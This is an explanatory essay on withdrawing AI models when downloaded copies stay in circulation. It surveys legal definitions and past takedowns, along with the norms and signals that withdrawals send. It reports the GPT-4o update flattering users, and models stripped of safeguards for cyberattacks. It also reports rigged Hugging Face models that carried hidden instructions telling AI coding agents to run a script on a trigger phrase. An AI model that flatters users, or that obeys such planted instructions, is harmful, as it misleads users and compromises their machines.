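# The value of withdrawing an AI model when copies remain in circulation

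## What a withdrawal removes and what it leaves behind

Withdrawing an AI model means ending the official supply of a model that people can already use. A developer, hosting platform or public authority may do this because of a safety problem, a legal complaint or a commercial decision. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, withdrawing it ends nearly all use. But many developers also publish their models as files that anyone can download, and those files keep working after a withdrawal. The downloads, mirrors and modified versions that still work are called residual copies. A withdrawal that leaves usable residual copies in circulation is called a leaky withdrawal.

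Cancelling a model before release differs from withdrawing it because the public does not yet have access to the model or copies of it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### How copies come to exist

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open release, describes them as parameters that govern how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. Copying the weights afterwards costs about as much as copying any other large file. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without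 asking the developer, who will probably never know.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users receive only the model's answers, through an app or a programming interface (API). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what this lets a developer do after release: watch how people use the model, limit how often they use it, cut off individual users, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy.

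An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. People often call such models "open source", though the training data and training code usually stay private. The same model can be available both through an API and as published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), co-written by the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how the company released GLM-5.3 in stages. Z.AI gave the model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider public through an API, and published the weights only after further safety checks. It could have reversed the earlier steps, but nobody can close a model again once its weights are published.

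After a model's file is released, people modify it by fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning might make the model better at legal drafting or at a language the developer neglected, but it can also remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. The modified model is a new file with a new name, and people who download it don't need the skill to make it themselves.

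Distillation, by contrast, trains a second model to imitate the answers of the first, so the second has its own weights and need not contain any of the original's. Because answers alone can be enough for distillation, it can also be done through a hosted service, and a model whose weights were never released or leaked can still leave an imitation behind. The imitation may be much weaker than the original, and whether to count it as a residual copy is partly a matter of taste. For preventing harm, what matters is whether it can still do the dangerous task.

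The AI security firm 10a Labs studied models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers and hobbyists share model files, whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that other users had repackaged each of these models more than twice on average, mostly into compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. The people who repackage models are largely a different group from those who remove the safeguards, so taking down the original upload leaves the compressed versions in place. A few accounts do much of the repackaging, which might give a determined platform somewhere to start.

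Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, examined image-generating models that their makers advertise for uses that at least one major platform forbids or restricts, such as sexual images or deepfakes. Of nearly 24,000 such models on eight platforms, counting versions and copies separately, about 41% had mirrors on other platforms. One of the eight, CivArchive, is a catalogue that began as a way to preserve access to models removed elsewhere. It listed 997 models that were no longer on Civitai, their original platform, but that people could still get. These made up 12% of the harmful models that Wang and colleagues found in the archive. Removed models survive often enough to have infrastructure that supports them, but the 12% is not their survival rate, since a model that disappeared everywhere would not be in the archive.

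### Four acts of withdrawal

"Pulling" a model can mean at least four things, and they reach different copies.

The most direct way to withdraw a model is to end its hosted service. Whoever runs the computers can do this, and it stops every user of that service at once, including skilled and determined ones. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists shutdown as the last step a developer can take when a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, after blocking particular users, limiting how much anyone can use it, switching off features and prohibiting certain applications. The scheme excludes open models because these restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. A shutdown does not affect downloaded copies or other companies that host the same weights. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 entries for the harmful image models they studied in the catalogues of two such companies,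 nearly all of them at one. Someone who loses the official service may therefore find a hosted substitute without downloading anything.

Delisting removes the files from a download page, which prevents new downloads from that page but doesn't affect copies people already have. Either the uploader or the host, the platform that stores the files, can do it. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. A month later another GLM-5.3 by the same uploader, also without its safeguards, was still available there to anyone who accepted the conditions, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Delisting still makes a model less convenient to get, and that is enough to stop plenty of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal by the big platforms as a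 significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get a copy that somebody has rehosted or kept.

A developer may also revoke the licence, the legal permission to use the files. This changes a copy's legal status but doesn't stop it from running. Whether a developer can revoke a licence depends on its terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 lets Meta terminate it for breach, after which the user must delete the model, whereas the *Apache License 2.0* grants an irrevocable copyright licence to those who keep to its terms. Revocation is most likely to influence companies that have lawyers and something to lose, while a person already using the model to commit fraud has little reason to care about it.

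The fourth act is a recall, which is meant to reach the copies people already hold. A developer can request a recall, but ordering one requires the backing of a public authority.

### Recall in the EU AI Act

*Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. A withdrawal is any measure meant to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall is any measure meant to get a system back from its deployers (roughly, the organisations and professionals using it), take it out of service or disable it. The legal meaning of "withdrawal" is therefore narrower than the everyday one. It covers measures that stop future supply, such as closing a service or taking down a download page, while recall covers anything already delivered.

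The distinction is a familiar one for physical products. A manufacturer that recalls a toaster can often trace the buyers, and a buyer who sends the toaster back no longer has a toaster. Each of the three routes in the Act's definition runs into trouble with a downloaded file:

- Return achieves nothing by itself, because sending a file back leaves the sender's copy in place.
- Taking the model out of service depends on finding the people who hold it and getting them to cooperate. Tse and colleagues point out that after download there is no central point from which a developer can observe use or redistribution.
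- Disabling it from a distance requires some kind of lock, and ordinary weights have none. Researchers are working on encrypted weights that run only with an authorised key, but Tse and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated this at the scale of frontier models. The developer would also have to build the lock in before release.

The Act's wording causes further difficulty. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's copy at home arguably falls outside the definition of recall. "Making available on the market" covers free as well as paid supply, but only in the course of a commercial activity, so it is unclear whether a volunteer's mirror counts. The definitions of withdrawal and recall concern an AI "system", the working product, while *Article 93*, which lets the European Commission request either, refers to "the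 model". None of this exempts open-weight developers from the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* treats a download as one way of placing a model on the market, alongside APIs and cloud services.

The definitions also use the word "aiming", so a measure can legally be a recall even if most copies survive it, and the label doesn't show how many copies stopped working. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explicitly allows for this problem in one narrow area, systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. When people get around such a system's safeguards, the recitals call for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and they specifically mention open-source releases.

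### The direct effect, in numbers

Some invented figures help separate the direct effect of a withdrawal from the effect of people's reactions to it. Suppose people try to use a model for harm 100 times a month, 60 times through the developer's hosted service and 40 times through copies. One attempt in ten succeeds, so there are 10 successes a month. The developer then ends the hosted service. Of the 60 monthly attempts there, 15 move to copies and 45 stop. That leaves 55 attempts a month, of which 5.5 succeed if the success rate stays the same.

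The fall from 10 to 5.5 is the direct effect, which is the drop in harmful use that comes from the model being harder to obtain. It equals the success rate times the number of hosted attempts times the share of those attempts that do not move to copies, which here is 0.10 × 60 × 0.75, or 4.5 successes a month. The calculation leaves out the 40 attempts that already went through copies because closing the service does not affect them.

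The result depends heavily on the share of attempts that move to a copy, and the four acts can together reduce that share. If hosts also delisted the files, and only 5 of the 60 attempts moved to a copy, 45 attempts and 4.5 successes would remain.

The example assumes that an attempt is as likely to succeed with a copy as with the hosted service. The rate could be lower for copies, since a compressed model on a home computer may be less capable. It could also be higher, because a copy may have no safeguards and nobody monitors its use. Suppose copies succeed 20% of the time and the hosted service still 10%. Then the withdrawal reduces successes only from 14 to 11. If copies succeed 40% of the time, the direct effect disappears, because the 15 attempts that moved to copies now produce 6 successes, as many as the 60 hosted attempts did. Above 40%, closing the service increases the number of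 successes. This is a real possibility for a model whose safeguards prevented most of the misuse, and a developer should estimate the two rates separately before assuming that a shutdown helps.

The count covers only attempts with this one model. If some of the 45 attempts that stopped have moved to a rival's model, total harm falls by less than 4.5. The count also leaves out the loss to lawful users, who lose the service too.

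With those reservations, take 4.5 as the direct effect. What else does the act change, for better or worse? There are six effects to examine:

- Norms may shift if developers and the public read the withdrawal as a judgement that nobody should have released the model. This is an expressive effect, a change in beliefs or norms that comes from what an act communicates.
- Regulators and courts may treat it as a precedent in later cases.
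- It may change who is liable when somebody causes harm with a residual copy.
- Other developers may hold back risky releases because they expect to bear the cost of pulling them, which is deterrence.
- People may believe the danger has fallen further than it has and take less care, which is false reassurance.
- The attempt to suppress the model may draw attention to it and prompt more copying, the Streisand effect, in which case the 55 remaining attempts would grow.

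## What happened when released AI models were pulled

Most evidence about past withdrawals comes from news reports and download counters. The reports usually cover who withdrew the model, the reason they gave and whether copies turned up. They contain much less about whether anyone behaved differently afterwards, partly because companies seldom announce decisions not to release something.

Hugging Face's download figures count requests for a model's files over roughly the previous month. A high figure means that people, or their software, still depend on a copy, but it doesn't show how many people do, because one automated system that fetches a model every morning adds about thirty downloads.

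### Takedowns by hosting platforms

An account called Audnai uploaded the GLM-5.3 variant for cyberattacks that Hugging Face took down in October 2026, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Audnai still had other versions on the platform, including one with a claim that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account, dealignai, offered a GLM-5.3 derivative that it claimed had passed tests on producing ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types).

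Hugging Face's policy forbids models meant for breaking into systems or generating malicious code, so it arguably covered these uploads too. The platform may have acted on the first one because its maker was so open about its purpose, but it left up a model labelled "CyberStrike-OffSec". In July the platform already hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, so one takedown can't have changed the supply much. Z.AI's original weights were still public, as was Heretic, a tool for stripping safeguards out of a model, so anyone who missed the deleted version could make a rough equivalent. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward responded by calling for a conversation about what Hugging Face should host, which suggests that the takedown hadn't settled that question.

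A second group of removals in 2026 was meant instead to protect the people who downloaded the files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious "uncensored" models. Two had a Windows trojan attached to the end of the file. The other three contained hidden instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". All five models were still online on November 27, by which time people had downloaded them 2,428 times.

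Two days later Hugging Face had disabled all five, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed. But one of the files was still available from Ollama, another catalogue of models that people run on their own computers, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick found that the digital fingerprints of the two files matched exactly.

Withdrawals rarely happen under better conditions. The host acted within two days of malspark's announcement, and the people holding copies were the intended victims, so they had good reason to delete them once they learned of the danger. The two trojan models only received the trigger that starts the malware in an update on November 26, so anyone who downloaded them earlier has a file that contains the trojan but may seem to work normally. When a model helps its holder attack somebody else, even a well-publicised warning gives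 the holder no reason to delete it.

Platforms have also removed whole categories of model at once. In 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, banned models designed to recreate the likeness of real people, which users had used to make nonconsensual pornography. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The survival rate can't be calculated without the total number that Civitai banned, but 5,000 is too many for a few people to have saved their favourites by hand. The finding is consistent with the mirrors and the preservation archive that Wang and colleagues found for harmful image models.

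Hugging Face's restriction of GPT-4chan in June 2022 is an early example of a host withdrawing a model in steps. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had trained a language model on posts from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan notorious for racist abuse. He then let the model post there without telling the other users. Hugging Face first stopped visitors from trying the model on its page, and later disabled downloads. By accounts from the time, people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and someone uploaded a copy to the Internet Archive. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning Kilcher's actions. They objected to the posting at least as much as to the release of the weights, so the statement is hard to read as a reaction to the takedown.

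### Developers who deleted their own models

Microsoft came closer than most developers to withdrawing a model in time. On April 15, 2024, its researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and within hours the company deleted it from Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code. In a statement reproduced by Android Authority, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive or offensive output. Nobody at Microsoft said they had found the model to be dangerous. Microsoft's rules required an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before anyone published it, according to an employee whose account appears in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

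Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2 within hours of releasing it, but several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that sold access to hosted models, had launched its own version shortly before the deletion and kept it running. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* described a surge of interest after the withdrawal, with Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic and "many folks" mirroring it. This was the impression of a company selling access to the model, and OctoAI gave no figures to support it.

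OctoAI also had a testing company, Vijil, check the model's toxicity with 9,900 prompts. WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% on average across nine categories, such as insults, threats and sexually explicit text. Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, the base model Microsoft's team had started from, passed 89.46%. OctoAI reported 92.93% for a third model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but this must be a mistake, because that model scored at least 95.4% in every category and its nine scores average about 98.5%.

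With that correction, WizardLM-2 was less toxic than its base model and about as toxic as a popular model that anyone could already download. By this measure, the withdrawal didn't keep an unusually toxic model from the public. The measure is narrow, because a polite model can still help with a cyberattack, and Vijil's categories didn't cover such help.

People were still downloading copies of WizardLM-2 more than two years after the deletion. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the page for one re-upload of the largest version, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Like the pages of current models, it includes instructions for running the model with several common tools. It also lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits redistribution, so the people who re-uploaded the model could argue that they had permission. It is unclear whether Microsoft changed anything internally.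 The company declined to comment to 404 Media, and the team said only that it was hurrying to complete the missing test.

Runway, by contrast, deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost two years after releasing it. Runway had created this image generator with funding from Stability AI, and it became one of the most widely used of its kind. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) described it as "particularly implicated" in the production of child sexual abuse material. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

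Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024. The next day it called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The explanation didn't mention abuse imagery, although David Thiel, one of the Stanford researchers, was calling that week for the withdrawal of models that could produce it. Runway may have been responding to the criticism or just retiring unmaintained work, but its public statement supports only the second explanation and would have given other developers little guidance.

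Stability AI had asked Hugging Face to remove the model as a leak of intellectual property when Runway published it in October 2022. The Hugging Face discussion thread *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)* records that the platform marked the rights as disputed and waited for a formal legal request, then closed the matter after Stability AI's lawyers reversed course. The best opportunity to limit copying therefore passed during a commercial dispute, well before Thiel's findings.

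By 2024 many programs and tutorials linked to Runway's page. The deletion broke those links, but they were easy to repair. When the user aki0327 asked in the forum thread *License Agreement Error* how to get the model from the missing page, a reply suggested another Hugging Face page with the same content. The files on that page date from early September 2024, so the mirror was in place within about ten days of the deletion. In November 2025 it had 2.36 million monthly downloads, and a companion model for editing parts of an image had 476,000, according to Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*.

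Those figures show that the model remained in ordinary, large-scale use on the platform Runway had removed it from. They don't show how far use fell after the deletion, because that would require a count from Runway's own page just before it. In 2026, the main mirror had about 240 times as many monthly downloads as the WizardLM-2 re-upload. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on a gaming computer, while the WizardLM-2 version has 141 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware. Newer language models have also given people little reason to look for WizardLM-2, so the difference can't simply be credited to Microsoft's speed.

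The oldest of these cases is DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its anonymous creator shut it down in June 2019, a day after the technology site Motherboard reported on it. The creator wrote that the probability of misuse was too high and predicted that some copies would circulate anyway. They did, and GitHub spent part of that summer removing re-creations of the software. In 2020 the security firm Sensity reported on a service on the messaging app Telegram that it believed ran on a version of DeepNude. Users of the service had shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. The creator's reason for the withdrawal, the frankest given in any of these cases, evidently didn't deter the people who built that service.

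### Withdrawals that left an official route open

Meta announced the language model LLaMA in February 2023 and supplied its weights only to researchers who applied and were approved. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on 4chan. Approved researchers kept their access, but Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face. At least one was about a script that downloaded the weights but did not contain them. Such notices can get a convenient link taken off a large website, but BitTorrent users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central host that could remove it.

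Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to criticise its handling of the LLaMA release. In July, a few months after the leak and the takedown notices, Meta released the next version much more widely, publishing the weights of Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses. Meta may have planned this all along, and its notices protected its control over licensing as well as any interest in safety. Either way, it is hard to argue that pulling the model made Meta more cautious.

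Google deliberately left even more in place in autumn 2025 when it removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website where people can try the company's models. When asked about Senator Marsha Blackburn, Gemma had produced false accusations of sexual misconduct and links to news articles that did not exist. Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive on October 31, and Google announced the removal within hours. Google was vague about its reasons, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) noted that developers could still reach the model through an API. Copies that people had already downloaded also kept working.

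Google said Gemma was never meant to answer consumers' factual questions. If so, the choice of what to withdraw makes some sense, because the people most likely to believe a false accusation are those typing a question into a website, and they lost access. But the model itself had not changed, so any app that a developer had built on it could produce the same accusation.

Blackburn did not accept the remedy. Google had told her that such errors are unavoidable in all large language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. In her reply, included in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she wrote that neither claim was accurate. Google had acted within hours of a lawmaker's complaint, but the limited scope of its action then drew a further complaint.

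### Withdrawals that came with a replacement

LAION-5B is a dataset, not a model, but it is a useful case because its makers repaired it. LAION, a German non-profit, had collected more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used the collection to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 Thiel reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset down and in August 2024 published a version with more than 2,000 links removed.

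Unlike a bare deletion, a replacement gives people who hold the old version a reason and a means to stop using it. LAION designed the new release so that they could compare it with their own copy and find what to delete. A university laboratory has little reason to risk keeping the contaminated version, but someone who wants the worst of the material may keep it anyway. Cleaning a dataset also doesn't change the models that developers have already trained on it. ABC News reported that Thiel commended LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution.

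When OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, no copies remained in circulation because the model was hosted. The update had made the model, which ran ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day.

OpenAI then said that it would treat behavioural problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other test results looked good. No other developer in these cases made as clear a public commitment to change its practice. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety. That was seventeen months after the rollback, which is only one of many things that could have influenced the decision.

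### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who acted, and the stated or apparent reason | What stayed available | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 variant, 2026 | Hugging Face; advertised for cyberattacks | Similar variants on the same platform | Calls to discuss hosting policy |
| Five rigged models, 2026 | Hugging Face; hidden malware | Downloaded files; one copy on Ollama | Public warnings to users |
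| Models of real people, 2025 | Civitai; pressure from payment processors | Over 5,000 re-uploads on Hugging Face | Users moved to another host |
| Gemma, 2025 | Google; false claims about a senator | API and downloaded weights | Senator rejected the remedy |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI; sycophancy | Nothing | Stricter launch rule |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft; missed toxicity test | Re-uploads; 9,808 monthly downloads in 2026 | No public change |
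| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway; "planned deprecation" | Mirror; 2.36 million monthly downloads in 2025 | No public change |
| LAION-5B, 2023 | LAION; links to abuse images | Old copies and models trained on them | Cleaned version in 2024 |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta; leaked weights | BitTorrent copies; approved access | Wider release of Llama 2 |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face; abusive output and use | Over 1,000 earlier downloads; an archived copy | Researchers condemned the deployment |
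| DeepNude, 2019 | Its creator; risk of misuse | Copies and re-creations | Similar services appeared |

These cases became news, often because copies survived. A little-known model that disappears completely gets no press coverage, so a list like this one probably overstates how often copies survive a withdrawal.

The cases also can't show how much use a withdrawal prevented, because none has a similar model that its developer kept available for comparison. If Microsoft had kept the official WizardLM-2 page up, the model might have had 100,000 downloads a month in 2026, or it might have had the same 9,808 through a different page. Comparing the cases with each other doesn't help much either, because the models vary in size, usefulness and time spent online, all of which affect copying.

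WizardLM-2 shows that deleting a model within hours does not reliably contain it, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that a model can stay in mass use after its developer has dropped it. One example is enough to establish each of these points. The table contains much less evidence about what developers do after a withdrawal. Among those whose withdrawals left copies behind, Meta made the clearest next move, becoming more open for commercial reasons of its own.

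A host could collect better evidence without much difficulty by recording a model's downloads before a withdrawal, tracking the mirrors on its own platform afterwards, and doing the same for a comparable model that stayed up. Hugging Face already has much of the data needed, although its counters don't include files that people share over BitTorrent or keep on their own disks.

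## How a withdrawal can change norms about releasing models

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group behave or ought to behave. Testing models before release, for example, would be a norm among AI developers if each company did it partly because it believed the others did and partly because it would look careless otherwise. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 after releasing it without a toxicity test. The deletion didn't contain the model, but it might still have taught other companies that skipping the test is embarrassing, a change in beliefs that download counts can't measure.

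People who defend leaky withdrawals on these grounds may think that condemning a wrong has value in itself, whatever anyone does afterwards. Or they may think that condemnation changes what people do, which is a prediction that could be wrong.

### Condemnation for its own sake

Joel Feinberg argued in a 1965 article, "The Expressive Function of Punishment", that a prison sentence differs from a parking fine because it also expresses disapproval. Philosophers have widely acknowledged this feature of punishment since then, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*. By the same reasoning, a company expresses disapproval when it withdraws an image generator because people use it to make abuse images, but not when it retires a model because it is unprofitable.

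Anderson and Pildes (2000), in *Expressive Theories of Law*, extend the idea to law and to everyday conduct. They hold that an action expresses an attitude towards people through the reasons behind it, and that whether the action is right depends on that attitude. For example, a person who doesn't visit their mother in hospital is considerate if the reason is to avoid infecting her, but callous if it is to avoid an unpleasant afternoon. A developer could similarly ask whether anyone who cared about a model's victims would accept subscription revenue as a reason to keep supplying it, and the answer doesn't depend on how many copies are in circulation.

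Anderson and Pildes also draw on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that a theory of rational choice should count what an act symbolises as well as what it causes. But they don't recommend empty gestures. They treat proper expression as a constraint on how people pursue their goals, as grammar constrains speech, rather than something to maximise. They add that ignoring an act's consequences is itself a way of failing to care about the people it affects. Closing a hosted service would therefore be a poor way to show concern for the victims of attacks if it pushed users towards copies without safeguards and more attacks succeeded as a result.

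Adler (2000) questioned whether the meaning of a law or official act matters morally in itself. An insulting law may frighten the people it insults or encourage others to mistreat them, but a critic can take these effects into account without any theory of expression. Adler also asked how a collective body such as a state could have attitudes to express.

Anderson and Pildes answer the question about collectives with the example of a residents' association. Every member may dislike a neighbour, but if they jointly commit to ignoring such dislikes, the association can still treat the neighbour as a friend. This answer applies fairly well to companies. If Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 because its release had skipped the company's approval process, the deletion expressed the company's commitment to that process, whatever its employees privately thought. The disagreement over whether meaning matters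 in itself arose partly because Adler was attacking theories about the linguistic meaning of laws, while Anderson and Pildes were defending a theory about the reasons for actions.

The claim that condemnation has value in itself is hard to refute, but it is hard to say how much. That value might be reason enough to withdraw a model when doing so has almost no downside, but it seems too weak a reason to take a useful model away from thousands of lawful users. A developer facing that choice would want some reason to think that the withdrawal will change what people do.

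### The objection that someone else will supply it

A host deciding whether to delist a model may reason that delisting makes no difference because people will get the model elsewhere. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because an equally able scientist would otherwise take it.

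Glover also considered harms that many people cause together. In his example, a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits each steal one bowl. Later, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit noticeably harms any one villager. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the total harm, because otherwise the villagers would go without lunch and nobody would have done anything wrong.

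The conclusion about the beans doesn't fully apply to mirrors, because one good mirror can serve nearly everyone, so their contributions don't add up as the beans do. If a hundred sites host a withdrawn model, together they make it easy to get, but a host that deletes its copy while the other 99 remain may achieve almost nothing directly. The objection is therefore strong against a host acting alone.

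It also gets stronger with time. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a framework from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) notes that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, so a rival supplier may appear within a year even if none exists today.

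The other suppliers are also making choices, and a norm against supplying the model would change what they do, so it is a mistake to object as if their behaviour were fixed. The host's excuse is sound only if its own act has no influence on them.

### From one developer to the next

A withdrawal can change norms only if other developers notice it, read it as a judgement that nobody should release such a model, and believe that the company means it. Enough of them then have to act on that judgement. Many withdrawals of obscure models probably go unnoticed. Runway presented its deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as routine, so other developers had little reason to see a judgement in it.

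Legal scholars have described similar processes for laws. Cass Sunstein argued in 1996 that a law can change behaviour by changing norms, apart from any punishment it threatens. Richard McAdams's 2015 book *The Expressive Powers of Law* describes two ways law can work without coercion, which Nadler (2017) calls its coordination and information functions. A withdrawal could serve both. It might give developers who already want a common standard something definite to agree on, such as "no release without this test", and they might also learn from it that a company with inside knowledge of the model thinks it is dangerous. Nadler adds that law shapes individual attitudes mainly through the groups people belong to, which suggests that a developer will care more about how other developers react than about the withdrawal itself.

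In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that helps explain why it is so hard to predict whether others will follow. In the model, each member of a group has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that member will. Suppose one of ten AI developers adopts pre-release testing whatever the rest do, and the other nine have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The developer with a threshold of 1 joins the first, the developer with a threshold of 2 then joins them, and so on until all ten test their models.

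If the lowest threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the rest stay the same, the first developer adopts testing but nobody follows, so the group has one adopter instead of ten. The average threshold among the other nine rises only from 5 to about 5.1, a change that would barely show in a survey of their opinions.

If a withdrawal persuaded any one of the nine in this second group to start testing, there would be two adopters, and everyone else would follow in turn. The same withdrawal might have much less effect in a group whose thresholds have a gap elsewhere. If the thresholds were 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the process would stop at five adopters, with half the industry still not testing its models.

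This makes past cases hard to interpret. A withdrawal that nobody imitated may have needed only one more developer to start a general change, and one that came just before a general change may have been only the last small contribution to it. The model also applies only if each new adopter makes adoption more attractive to the rest. Among competing companies the reverse can happen, because a developer that skips testing may gain more customers as its rivals slow down to test.

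Two announcements in September 2026 look like the beginning of such a cascade. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Two days later, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google may have found its decision easier to announce once a rival had gone first. But the order of events doesn't establish that one decision influenced the other, since two days is very little time to change plans for a flagship model and the companies may simply have had similar worries about similar models.

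### Why a cheap withdrawal persuades less

Other developers can't observe a company's motives directly, but they can observe what it gives up. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. CSET defines these as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down or fail to keep their word. The report distinguishes four kinds:

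- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. OpenAI did this after the GPT-4o rollback when it said that sycophancy could block a launch.
- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, as when a company builds expensive testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due in the future. A company that keeps a popular hosted model offline pays one every month in lost fees.
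- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover some of them later, for example by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

Anthropic decided early on to hold back its model Claude until another company had released something similar. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treat this decision as a signal that relied on instalment costs.

The cost of a withdrawal affects what observers can learn about the company's motives. Suppose, to use invented figures, that withdrawing a model earns any company goodwill worth $5 million. A company that cares about preventing harm would pay a further $6 million for the harm that the withdrawal prevents, and an indifferent company would pay nothing for it. If the withdrawal costs $2 million in lost business, both companies would go ahead, so observers can't tell which kind they are watching. If it costs $8 million, only the company that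 cares would go ahead, so observers can infer that it cares. If it costs more than $11 million, neither company would withdraw the model.

When copies remain in circulation, there is a narrower range of costs at which a withdrawal lets observers tell whether a company cares about the harm. If copies are so common that the caring company expects to prevent harm it values at only $1 million, it will pay up to $6 million in total. Observers can then tell the two companies apart only if the withdrawal costs between $5 million and $6 million. A company might still pay more than $6 million to set an example, and observers would have good reason to believe it was serious. But the theory predicts that sincere developers will often leave a widely copied model up, and that many of the withdrawals people do see while copies remain will be cheap.

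Companies gave up little in several of the withdrawals in the previous section. Google removed Gemma from only one website, and Runway deleted an ageing model. OpenAI appears to have given up more by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

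Even an expensive act can stop being a credible signal of good intentions if companies find that it brings good publicity. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard such signals are to fake, how their meaning depends on context, and how perverse incentives change that meaning. For instance, a company could publicize the withdrawal of a model it had already planned to replace. After a few such announcements, other developers would be right to discount the next one.

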